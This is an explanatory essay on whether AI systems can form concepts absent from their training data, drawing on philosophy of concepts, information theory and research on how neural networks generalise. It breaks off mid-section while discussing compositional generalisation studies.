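# Can a capable AI system go beyond the concepts it was trained on?

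## What would it mean for a system to go beyond the concepts it was trained on?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, which describe the world in a particular set of terms. Chess records, for instance, describe games in terms of pieces, squares and moves. People sometimes have to change the terms they use. In 1900, chemists generally took all atoms of an element to be alike. By 1913 they needed a new concept, the isotope, to describe atoms of the same element with different masses. It is an open question whether an AI system could make such a change starting from data that lack the new concept, and people disagree about it partly because they mean different things by "beyond".

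### How a model gets its concepts

Most capable systems today are neural networks: layers of simple connected units, with numbers called weights that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network an immense number of examples from across the internet. A language model is trained at this stage to predict the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, and rewards or penalties make similar outputs more or less likely later. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from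 an automatic check of the answer.

A trained model can also learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, for example by inferring a rule from a few worked examples, which is called in-context learning. The training distribution is the range of inputs in the training data and how often each kind appears. Out-of-distribution generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs that differ systematically from that distribution.

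A system's *training ontology* is the set of kinds of object, property and relation that its training data describe or distinguish. It differs from the model's vocabulary of tokens. A language model with a token for every letter can spell "isotope" even if nothing in its training text contained the idea, and an old word can also express a new idea, as Cao and Yang note in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026). The training ontology also differs from a list of known facts. The discovery of gallium in 1875 added an item to a kind chemists already had, the element, whereas the isotope was a new kind. Some writers use "ontology" for what is inside the learner. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses it to cover an agent's own perception of objects and states. Reserving the term for the data lets us ask whether a learner's concepts can go beyond those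 in its data.

### Four grades of novelty

A system can produce something new in at least four senses, which differ a great deal in what they demand.

1. A *new instance* is a further case of a kind that the training data contain.
2. A *new combination* is an unseen arrangement of parts that each occur in the training data. Handling such arrangements correctly is compositional generalisation.
3. A *definable concept* is absent from the training data, but one can define it in terms of concepts that are present.
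4. A *new primitive* has no definition in the old terms, and it changes what one can state or what counts as true.

Suppose a system is trained only on sums of whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), such as 17 + 25 = 42, 6 + (3 + 9) = 18, and millions more. If it correctly answers 785 when given 318 + 467, which was not in its training data, it has handled a new instance. A lookup table of the training sums could not do this, but any working procedure for addition would. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) sets roughly this standard for intelligence, requiring the ability to generate further examples of a concept from given ones, although the concept can be very abstract (a horse and a car are both examples of "conveyance").

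A system trained on sums with brackets nested at most three deep could be tested on a sum with brackets nested twenty deep. The digits, plus signs and brackets would all be familiar, and only their arrangement would be new. If the system failed, that would suggest it had learned something specific to short sums rather than addition itself.

A system trained on addition but not multiplication could still form the concept of multiplication. Since 4 × 3 is 4 + 4 + 4, the system has formed the concept once it treats "add 4, three times over" as a single operation. Primes can then be defined as numbers above 1 that are not the product of two smaller whole numbers. However, a standard result in logic is that multiplication cannot be defined in a formal language that has only addition, equality and the ordinary logical words ("and", "not", "for every number"). Defining it also requires the idea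 of repeating a step a given number of times. Whether multiplication counts as definable for this system therefore depends on whether its data or design supplies that idea.

A new term can be nontrivial even if it can be defined using existing ones. Cao and Yang propose two tests for whether a term is worth adding. First, the term's definition and all the solutions written with it should be shorter in total than the solutions written without it. Second, the term should make it possible to solve some problems that could not be solved before within a fixed amount of search. Multiplication can pass both tests even though it can be defined as repeated addition. Writing 4,000 × 3,000 as a sum, for example, means writing 4,000 three thousand times.

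Negative numbers are different. Subtraction can still be defined, since 9 − 4 is the number that gives 9 when added to 4. By that definition, 5 − 8 would be the number that gives 5 when added to 8, but no whole number does. "5 − 8 has no answer" is therefore true in the training ontology, and a system that says so is correct. To answer −3, it has to give up that statement and others, such as the rule that adding never makes a number smaller. Cao and Yang, who argue that current systems cannot extend their own vocabulary in this way, also use negative numbers as an example.

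A mathematician may object that negative numbers can be defined using only whole numbers and pairing. The pair (5, 8) can stand for 5 − 8, pairs such as (5, 8) and (0, 3) can count as the same because 5 + 3 = 8 + 0, and rules can be given for adding pairs. This construction is sound, but someone still has to decide that the pairs are *numbers*, and therefore that 5 − 8 has "no answer" only in a restricted case. The objection shows that the line between a definable concept and a new primitive is less sharp than a list suggests. In a disputed case, it is probably more useful to ask whether the system gave up a statement that is treated as true in its training data.

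### Boden's kinds of creativity and Chollet's degrees of generalisation

The best-known classification of this sort comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Creativity in a Nutshell* describes three ways of having a new idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds ideas that were always possible within a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. She compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map but that the driver had never noticed. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have thoughts the old style ruled out.

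Boden's types of creativity match the four grades fairly well but not exactly. New combinations correspond to combinational creativity, and *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) draws the same parallel with compositional generalisation. However, Boden also requires a combination to have a point, which a sum with twenty brackets lacks. New instances and definable concepts belong to exploration, because the old rules already allow them. New primitives belong to transformation, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates in computational terms as changing the rules that decide which solutions are allowed.

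In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) try to measure the size of a transformation. They represent a field of science as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it needs, and they count how many rules depend on each assumption. For example, replacing Newton's absolute time requires changing the formula for momentum from mv to mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where m is mass, v velocity and c the speed of light. Without Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, the angles of a triangle need no longer add up to 180 degrees. They prove that the assumption with the most dependents is always an axiom, meaning that it rests on no other assumption. This follows almost at once from the definitions, since whatever depends on a rule also depends on the assumptions that rule needs. The theorem helps explain why new primitives are so disruptive, but not how anybody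 finds one, and Schapiro and colleagues say that they are not reconstructing the steps the scientists took.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them ("P-creative", for psychological) from ideas that are new in history ("H-creative"). A system that arrived at the concept of prime numbers unaided would be P-creative, even though Euclid already knew of them. Experiments that withhold a known concept to see whether it reappears test P-creativity, which Boden considers crucial for understanding how new ideas come about. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity.

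In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, sorts systems by how far they can generalise beyond familiar situations. A sorting program that has been proven correct shows no generalisation, because it faces no uncertainty. A system with local generalisation can handle new points from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. One with broad generalisation can handle a whole category of related tasks, including situations its designers did not foresee. One with extreme generalisation can handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

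Local generalisation is much the same as handling new instances, but otherwise the two scales measure different things. Chollet's scale concerns the distance between tasks, while the four grades concern concepts. A system might manage a very unfamiliar task by recombining old ideas cleverly, or form a new primitive while working on a single narrow problem. A high place on Chollet's scale is therefore weak evidence about which of the four grades a system has reached.

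### Better than the data, with the same concepts

Chollet's main complaint was that researchers can increase a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a system can score highly while generalising little. A related mistake is to suppose that a system that outperforms every person in its training data must have some idea that those people lacked.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on written records of human chess games, with nothing but the moves and the results to go on. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another only games by players rated up to 1300. Both went on to play at a rating of about 1500. The explanation is statistical. If k players produced the data in equal shares, a model that copies them perfectly plays each move with the average of their probabilities:

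f̄(move | position) = (1/k) × [f₁(move | position) + … + f_k(move | position)]

A model that perfectly copies a mixture of players has an expected result equal to the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. But experimenters can lower the model's *temperature*, a setting that concentrates its choices on the most probable moves, and this amounts to a majority vote among the players. Suppose that each of a hundred weak players finds the best move in a position four times in ten, and that their blunders scatter over many other moves. A perfect copy of the mixture also finds the best move four times in ten, while a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. This works only when the players make different errors. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

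*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes, one of which is voting. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only a fifth of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly, again because the errors cancelled out. A model can also benefit when experts write mostly about what they know, as lawyers comment more on law. The third route joins facts from different experts. If one expert knows the town where somebody was born and another knows which country the town is in, the model can name the country. This combination is new and useful, but every entity and relation in it was already in the training data.

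### Three checks for any experiment

The strength of a claim that a system formed its own concept depends on what the experimenters withheld, what they supplied, and who judged the result.

Withholding a concept from a system is harder than withholding a word. If a textbook drops the word "prime" but keeps the passages about numbers with no smaller factors except 1, it still contains the concept. Training data can also determine a concept without presenting it directly. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system called NEO that has to discover basic operations its training data never display directly, but the benchmark is designed so that the training combinations contain enough evidence, in principle, to recover all of them. Success there would be real inference from evidence, which is different from finding what the evidence leaves open. Withheld knowledge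 can also reach a model by accident through the data, the fine-tuning, the prompts or the grader, which is called *leakage*.

Leakage makes a model trained on the whole web a poor test subject. Its training data contain nearly every published concept in some wording, so a web-trained model that "invents" negative numbers has not shown that it can go beyond the concepts it was trained on. Searching the data for a telltale phrase does not solve the problem, because the same concept can appear in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the entire post-training dataset of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded test questions, which standard filters miss. When they fine-tuned models on such rewordings at realistic rates, scores on unseen questions from the same test rose about as much as with exact copies,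 or more. Material on a similar topic gave no such gain. They studied test scores rather than concepts, but a concept is, if anything, harder to filter out than a question because it has no fixed wording. Researchers therefore turn to artificial worlds, filtered data, or *vintage language models*, which they train from scratch only on text written before a chosen date.

Experimenters can also supply much of an apparently new idea themselves. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden credits the child with the idea unless an adult had been discussing the topic and had introduced some of the key ideas. A prompt can give ideas away in the same manner. The question "what is 5 − 8?" gives the arithmetic system a problem, but "suppose some number gives 5 when you add it to 8; what rules would it obey?" gives it most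 of the discovery, because the hard part was to suppose that such a number could exist. Evidence that a researcher has selected because it points to the answer is also a hint, though a less obvious one. Chollet's distinction between situations new only to the system and situations also new to its developers guards against some of this, because developers who know the answer can build it in without meaning to.

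The *verifier* is whatever a system relies on to judge whether an answer is right, such as a game result, a proof checker, an experiment or a human judge. A verifier built from the old concepts can reject the new one. For example, an answer key for whole-number arithmetic marks −3 wrong, so a system trained against that key will learn to stop giving that answer. A human judge poses the opposite problem, because the person, rather than the system, may be the one who recognises the good idea among many poor ones. Boden's examples include programs that produce striking images by changing their own rules at random, while a person picks the best at each generation. She says that making the transformations is relatively easy, and that the hard part is stating clearly enough what we value. Cao and Yang think the problem is more fundamental for scientific concepts such as entropy or the gene, because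 much of their worth appeared only in theories and experiments that nobody could have described before the concepts existed.

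## Is there a reason in principle why it could not?

None of the three general arguments that a system must keep to the concepts it was trained on proves that conclusion, though each establishes a real limit. Careful experiments are therefore still needed. The arguments concern the hypotheses a learner can frame, the information in its data, and the number of different rules that fit the same data.

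### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning cannot give anyone a concept they were previously unable to express. He began with a kind of experiment psychologists used to study concept learning, in which someone is shown a series of cards, told which ones are "flurps", and asked to work out the rule. If flurps are red squares, the person has to consider the hypothesis "flurps are red squares" and check it against the cards. They can do this only if they already have the concepts of red and square and can combine them, so they learn a new word for something they could already think. Fodor saw no other way to learn a concept. He concluded that people can learn concepts built out of simpler ones they already have, but that any other concept must be innate or arrive through something other than learning,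 such as a blow to the head.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do what Fodor thought impossible when they learn to count. A two-year-old typically learns "one, two, three, four, five" as a kind of rhyme, knowing the order of the words but not what they mean. The child can also keep track of three or four objects, and can tell roughly which of two large collections is bigger, but neither ability lets the child represent *exactly seven*. Over many months the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". A child at the "two" stage who is asked for five toys will grab a handful. Usually at around three and a half or four, the child realises that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the collection, and this gives meaning to the remaining words all at once. Carey calls the process bootstrapping.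 The learner memorises symbols that have an order but no meaning, and later gives them meaning by analogy with things they already understand.

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield had objected to an earlier version of this account in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006). At the moment of realisation, the child knows the meanings of only a few number words, and many number systems fit those meanings. The numbers might go on for ever, or return to the start after a certain point, as the hours do on a clock. A child who settles on the endless series must already prefer it, so the analogy does not explain where that concept came from.

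In *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) built a computer model of the process. Their learner looked for short programs that matched the way adults use number words, and it went through much the same stages as children. It could also have expressed a clock-like system, but its preference for simple programs led it to the ordinary one. But they had given it recursion, which lets a procedure call itself, as a building block, so it could express the counting rule from the start. Fodor could fairly have claimed the model as support for his view. As with multiplication and repeated addition, what the learner can express depends heavily on what the designer supplies.

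Neural networks may seem to escape the argument, since they learn by adjusting weights rather than testing sentences. Mathematicians showed in 1989 that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough. For example, three lights that can each be on or off have eight possible patterns. A concept such as "at least two lights are on" is defined by which patterns it covers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. A small network with the right weights can compute any of them.

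Fodor would reply that the network could express all 256 concepts before training, and that training merely selected one. That seems correct, but it greatly weakens the argument here. A network's design determines what it can express, but the training ontology depends on the data, which may include names or definitions for only a few of the 256. A learner can therefore satisfy Fodor's rule and still form a concept that nobody gave it.

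The 1989 result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it implies nothing about inputs outside the chosen range. It also covers only functions of the input, so if the right answer depends on a fourth light that the network cannot see, no choice of weights will let the network compute it.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory turns the problem of the unseen light into a theorem. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the training data and Z the trained model. If the world affects the model only through the data, the three form a *Markov chain*, written X → Y → Z, and the data-processing inequality holds:

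I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that Y and Z together carry about X:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The model Z adds nothing about X for someone who already knows the data Y, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y). If somebody switches the fourth light at random, independently of the other three, the data contain no information about it, and training on them cannot produce any.

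The theorem applies only if all the model's information about the world comes through Y. But designers who know the answer can build part of it into the network, and an agent that runs experiments keeps adding to Y. The limit also depends on the whole dataset rather than its best contributor, so a model can outperform everyone it learned from without violating the inequality.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained chess models on the games of weak players. With ordinary sampling, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the top move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, about 23 per cent of the time. This rose to 30 per cent at a temperature close to zero, where the model nearly always plays its most probable move. Its estimated chance of winning improved by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where weak players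 tend to blunder. The model outplayed the people it imitated by making fewer mistakes, which required no new concept. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that the effect is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that people read too much into results like the data-processing inequality, because these results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, the rules of chess already contain everything that follows from them. A learner with limited time has to work out those consequences, which is why AlphaZero, a program that began with only the rules, needed megabytes of weights to store what it learned.

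They define a quantity called *epiplexity* to measure how much structure a limited learner can extract. For data X and a time limit T, one looks among the programs that run within the limit for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the second term measures whatever still looks random to the learner. We can roughly estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run by adding up how much the model's error at each step exceeds its final error.

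Finzi and colleagues tested this on simple cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the next state for each of the eight possible patterns, so it takes only eight bits to write down, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little structure to extract. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Although the three rules are the same length, they gave a learner with limited computing power very different amounts to learn.

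Even the order of the data matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games and found more epiplexity when each game began with the final position, followed by the moves that led to it, than when the moves came first. Both orders contain the same information in the usual sense, but working backwards from the final position is harder and apparently leads a model to represent the board in more detail. The difference disappeared when little compute was available.

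The structure can include new concepts. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which some patterns behave like objects. One of them, the glider, is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders are not part of the rules, and an observer with unlimited time would not need the concept, because it could calculate every cell. A limited learner does better by working out what kinds of object there are and how they move.

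This is a good reply to anyone who cites the inequality to show that a model cannot form a concept its data do not name. The inequality still holds, though. A glider is a definable concept, and someone who knows the rules and the starting grid learns no further fact about that world by recognising one. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular unfamiliar task, since the structure a model has extracted may be irrelevant to that task.

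### Grue, and why every learner needs a bias

Data that fit one concept usually fit many others as well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the data fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two generalisations differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2100, and there are no data about those yet.

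One objection is that grue is an artificial concept because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would need a date to define "green", which would mean grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a similar result about learning algorithms, called the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on inputs they have not seen. For example, suppose the training data for the three lights give the right answer for five of the eight patterns. Of the 256 concepts, 2³ = 8 still fit, one for each way of answering the remaining three patterns. Whatever a learner guesses for one of those three patterns, the guess is right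 under four of these concepts and wrong under the other four. The learner's average score is therefore 1.5 out of 3, the same as for tossing a coin.

The usual reply is that the rules we meet in practice are not a random sample of all possible rules. With 30 lights instead of three, a concept has to give an answer for about a billion patterns. Almost all possible concepts have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, so nobody could learn them from examples. Scientists look for rules that can be stated in a few lines, and a learner biased towards short descriptions has an advantage in finding them. Abreu and colleagues rely on a bias of this sort to explain how a model can join facts from two experts when neither expert knew both. Their explanation requires that learning how facts combine is simpler for the model than memorising every combination.

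Goodman's question then becomes "short in which language?" A partial answer is that, as Finzi and colleagues note, the length of the shortest program for some data differs between two general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. A learner that starts with grue can therefore define green with a fixed amount of extra code. It might wrongly expect emeralds to be blue in 2100, and the data before then would give it no reason to change its mind, but it could correct itself after seeing a few green ones that year.

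A preference for simplicity can also discourage new concepts. If nothing in the data requires negative numbers, "5 − 8 has no answer" is a simpler account of whole-number arithmetic than one that includes them. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) presents a formal model of when a learner should add a concept. The model represents experiences as points in space, and the learner's concepts as the directions in which it can describe them. The learner tries to minimise its total squared error plus a fixed penalty λ for each direction. Suppose it has only the direction (1,0,0) and observes the point (1,2,0). It misses the 2, so its squared error is 4. If λ is 10, the penalty for a new direction is greater than the error it would remove. After three such observations the total error is 12, and the new direction is worth adding. Amornbunchornvej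 proves that a direction in which the old concepts leave no error is never worth adding.

The model is a proposal about how a rational learner should behave, not a claim about how language models work. It seems doubtful that imagined observations should count towards the total, as they do in the model. A learner could see (1,2,0) once, imagine it twice more, and adopt the new concept, although by the data-processing inequality the imagined copies contain no further information about the world. Still, the model makes it clear that a new concept is justified only if it removes enough error, and that errors too small or too rare do not justify one.

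### A falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for early work on the risks of advanced AI, is much more optimistic about what a learner can infer. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flash in a coded pattern. By studying the signal, people eventually work out that they are living in a simulation and what physics is like in its makers' world. Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how much evidence each observation contains. His most quoted claim is that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

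Yudkowsky qualifies this claim by adding that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis at that stage. The film would look the same under relativity as under Newton's theory of gravity. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Yudkowsky is describing a mind that thinks of relativity because its equations are short, and then keeps it on a list of possibilities. Neither the data-processing inequality nor Goodman's puzzle rules this out.

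The difficulty is the amount of searching. There are more than 10⁶⁰ programs up to 200 bits long, so no physical computer could try them all. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner does not have this limit, but a real one needs a way to reach the right hypothesis early. Philosophers use the term *abduction* for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. A theorem about ideal reasoners does not show that any actual system is good at abduction.

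### A flat Earth

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and has since founded a company to pursue that approach, thinks a system must interact with the world to get beyond inherited ideas. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine agents trained on human thought from different periods. One trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event through spirits, one from 1,000 years ago through God, and one from 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each of these explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that cannot do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

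Human feedback may not solve the problem, because the people giving it share the old ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls that in 2016 expert commentators took a move by the Go program AlphaGo for a mistake, but it later proved a key to the program's victory. If human raters had scored individual moves during training, they might well have trained the program not to play it.

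In an interview with *Wired*, Silver gave the simpler example of a language model trained in a society where everyone believes the Earth is flat. By Silver and Sutton's reasoning, the model would keep that belief until it could test it. Whether this is right depends on what else is in the training data.

Suppose the society keeps good survey records. A straight line that starts out level gradually rises above the Earth's curved surface. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point at distance d along the line is √(R² + d²) from the Earth's centre, where R is the Earth's radius. This exceeds R by about d²/2R when d is small. The Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so the gap is about 8 cm over 1 km and 7.8 m over 10 km. A surveyor whose measurements are accurate to 10 cm can detect the curvature only over distances greater than about 1.1 km, which means across a valley but not within a village.

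A large collection of short surveys might still be enough. If the errors are random and independent, averaging 100 readings reduces a typical error from 10 cm to 1 cm, which makes an 8 cm gap easy to detect. Averaging does not help if the errors all come from one badly made instrument. A model trained only on people's opinions about the shape of the Earth would have weaker evidence still, though those opinions might include travellers' reports that different stars are visible further south. Aristotle used such reports as evidence that the Earth is round.

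Measurements over 10 km can mislead people too. In 1838, Samuel Rowbotham watched a boat travel six miles along a straight canal in eastern England. On a round Earth it should have dropped out of sight, but he could still see it, so he concluded that the Earth was flat. Air close to the water had bent the light downwards and hidden the curve. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace repeated the test on the same canal in 1870 with markers placed well above the water. The middle marker appeared higher than those at the ends, as it should on a round Earth.

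Wallace's test supports Silver, because Wallace settled the matter by choosing a better measurement, which a model with a fixed dataset cannot do. But the learner does not always have to do the measuring. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits after finding that his best model for Mars disagreed by 8 arcminutes (about a quarter of the width of the full moon) with observations Tycho Brahe had made years earlier. Brahe's measurements were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, while older records, accurate to about 10, would have hidden the discrepancy. Silver and Sutton are right that somebody has to collect data precise enough to reveal the problem, but they may do so long before a learner sees the results.

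Experiments are also expensive. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports an exchange with Silver in which the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer pointed out that learning by trial and error works well when trials are fast and almost free, as in Go, but any physical experiment takes time and money. He added that some theories in particle physics already make predictions accurate to several decimal places, which makes them hard for an AI to replace. In terms of Amornbunchornvej's model, the existing concepts leave very little error for a new one to remove.

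### No name and no trace

A concept can be missing from training data in two ways. It has no *name* there if nothing in the data mentions or defines it, and no *trace* if the data would be the same whether or not the concept applied to anything. Fodor's argument does not show that a missing name is an obstacle, and the glider suggests that a limited learner can sometimes do without the name. If the trace is missing, a learner might still invent the concept, as Yudkowsky's superintelligence does with relativity, but it would have no evidence that the concept was correct.

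In 1900 chemists had no name for isotopes, and their tables of atomic weights were not enough to show that isotopes existed. Many of the lighter elements had weights close to a whole number, but chlorine's was about 35.5. The modern explanation is that roughly three-quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass of about 35 and the rest about 37. A learner could have proposed this from the table alone, but the table fitted equally well with the simpler idea that every chlorine atom weighs 35.5, and chemists had no strong reason to abandon that idea.

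Measurements published in 1914 showed that lead from some uranium ores had an atomic weight of about 206.5, compared with 207.2 for ordinary lead. A model trained on a table that gives only one figure for lead could not recover this difference, however much computing power it used, because the table does not contain it. But a model trained on the separate measurements would have evidence that atoms of lead are not all alike, even if the word "isotope" never appeared in its data.

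## What do neural networks do outside the range of their training?

A network's behaviour beyond its training examples depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads it to learn one rule rather than others that fit the same data. Researchers know this bias quite precisely for one common type of simple network, whose output continues in a straight line beyond the training data.

### Straight lines

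The building block of these networks is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. With a single input x, a weight w and a constant b, it computes

unit(x) = max(0, wx + b)

The graph of one unit is flat on one side of a corner and slopes in a straight line on the other. A network with one layer of units adds many such graphs together, so its output is a chain of straight segments. With enough corners, the chain can follow a curve very closely, but the number of corners is finite, so the output is a straight line beyond the last one.

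Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. In an idealised case, it fits the curve perfectly in that range and then continues in a straight line with the slope it has at the edge. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so beyond that point the network follows the line 2x − 1. It gives 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. The error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², so it grows with the square of the distance from the data. A network with a coarser fit, made of straight segments half a unit wide, does worse. Its last segment has a slope of 1.5, so it gives 4 at x = 3.

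A finite number of corners guarantees only that the line eventually becomes straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this usually happens almost as soon as the line leaves the training range. They proved that in a very wide two-layer network, the slope along any direction away from the origin approaches a constant, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/distance. They also trained networks of various depths and widths on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training data, which accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in those predictions.

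The rule "x² up to 1, and 2x − 1 after that" closely resembles Goodman's grue, because it fits the training data exactly as well as x² does but needs a cut-off that looks arbitrary to us. A ReLU network tends to learn this rule rather than x² because its parts produce straight lines.

The same bias is an advantage when the true rule is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can then extrapolate correctly if the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. If a network learns postage from weight and distance, but every parcel in its data travelled 100 km, it cannot learn the price per kilometre. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs were always negative.

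### Building in the right operation

Changing a network's activation function can help it extrapolate. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a unit that squares its input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces powers higher than two.

Finding the shortest route across a map is a more practical example. A *graph neural network* stores numbers for each point on a map and repeatedly updates them using the neighbouring points. Suppose a driver can reach town A in 4 hours and town B in 2, and the drive to town C takes 3 hours from A and 6 from B. The shortest time to C is min(4 + 3, 2 + 6) = 7 hours. If the designers build the minimum over neighbours into the network, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is a linear task. The more usual design sums over neighbours, so the trained part has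 to learn to produce the minimum. It can do this within the range of its data, but Xu and colleagues found that this design did much worse than the first on maps unlike those it had trained on.

The researchers also trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. Networks that received masses, positions and velocities did not extrapolate well to unfamiliar masses or distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of objects, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity adds no information, since it can be calculated from the masses and positions, but it made the extrapolation more accurate. It is also Newton's law of gravity, apart from a constant, so the researchers had given the networks the concept that a physicist would most want them to find.

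A looser constraint can help a little. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained networks to distinguish particle sprays produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. One version was penalized whenever its answer changed because the particles were described from a moving point of view, which should make no difference under relativity. The score was the chance of ranking a random pair in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. On sprays from Z bosons, which resemble W bosons, the penalty raised the score from 0.936 to 0.943. On sprays from top quarks, which look different, it raised the score from 0.42 to 0.53. Glowacki takes this as evidence of more general abstractions, but 0.53 is barely better than guessing.

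A larger number or a bigger map is only a new instance, which is grade 1 of the four grades of novelty. A network can fail at grade 1 if the new instance is far enough from its training data, and it can do much better at grade 2, so the grades are not ordered by difficulty.

### New combinations of familiar words

The best-known test of grade 2 is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Networks had to translate commands such as "walk twice and look" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the networks got more than 99 per cent of the remaining commands right. In a harder version, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every kind of phrase. A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" has no trouble with "jump twice", but the best network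 got only about 1 per cent of the new commands right. Networks also did badly when the correct output was longer than any in their training. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites SCAN among several tests in which performance drops sharply when familiar words appear in new contexts or in longer sentences.

Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem in 2023, in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of small tasks. Words changed meaning from task to task, and the network had to work out the new meanings from a few examples. This trained it to learn how words combine instead of memorising what they meant. The network did about as well as people on a test with invented words, and it got more than 99 per cent of the "jump" commands right.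 It still failed completely on SCAN's test of longer outputs, which its training tasks had not prepared it for.

It seems that the networks of 2018 could represent the general rule, but their training didn't require them to learn it. Li and Webb tested this idea more directly in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). They changed how varied the training data were and looked for the rule inside the network.

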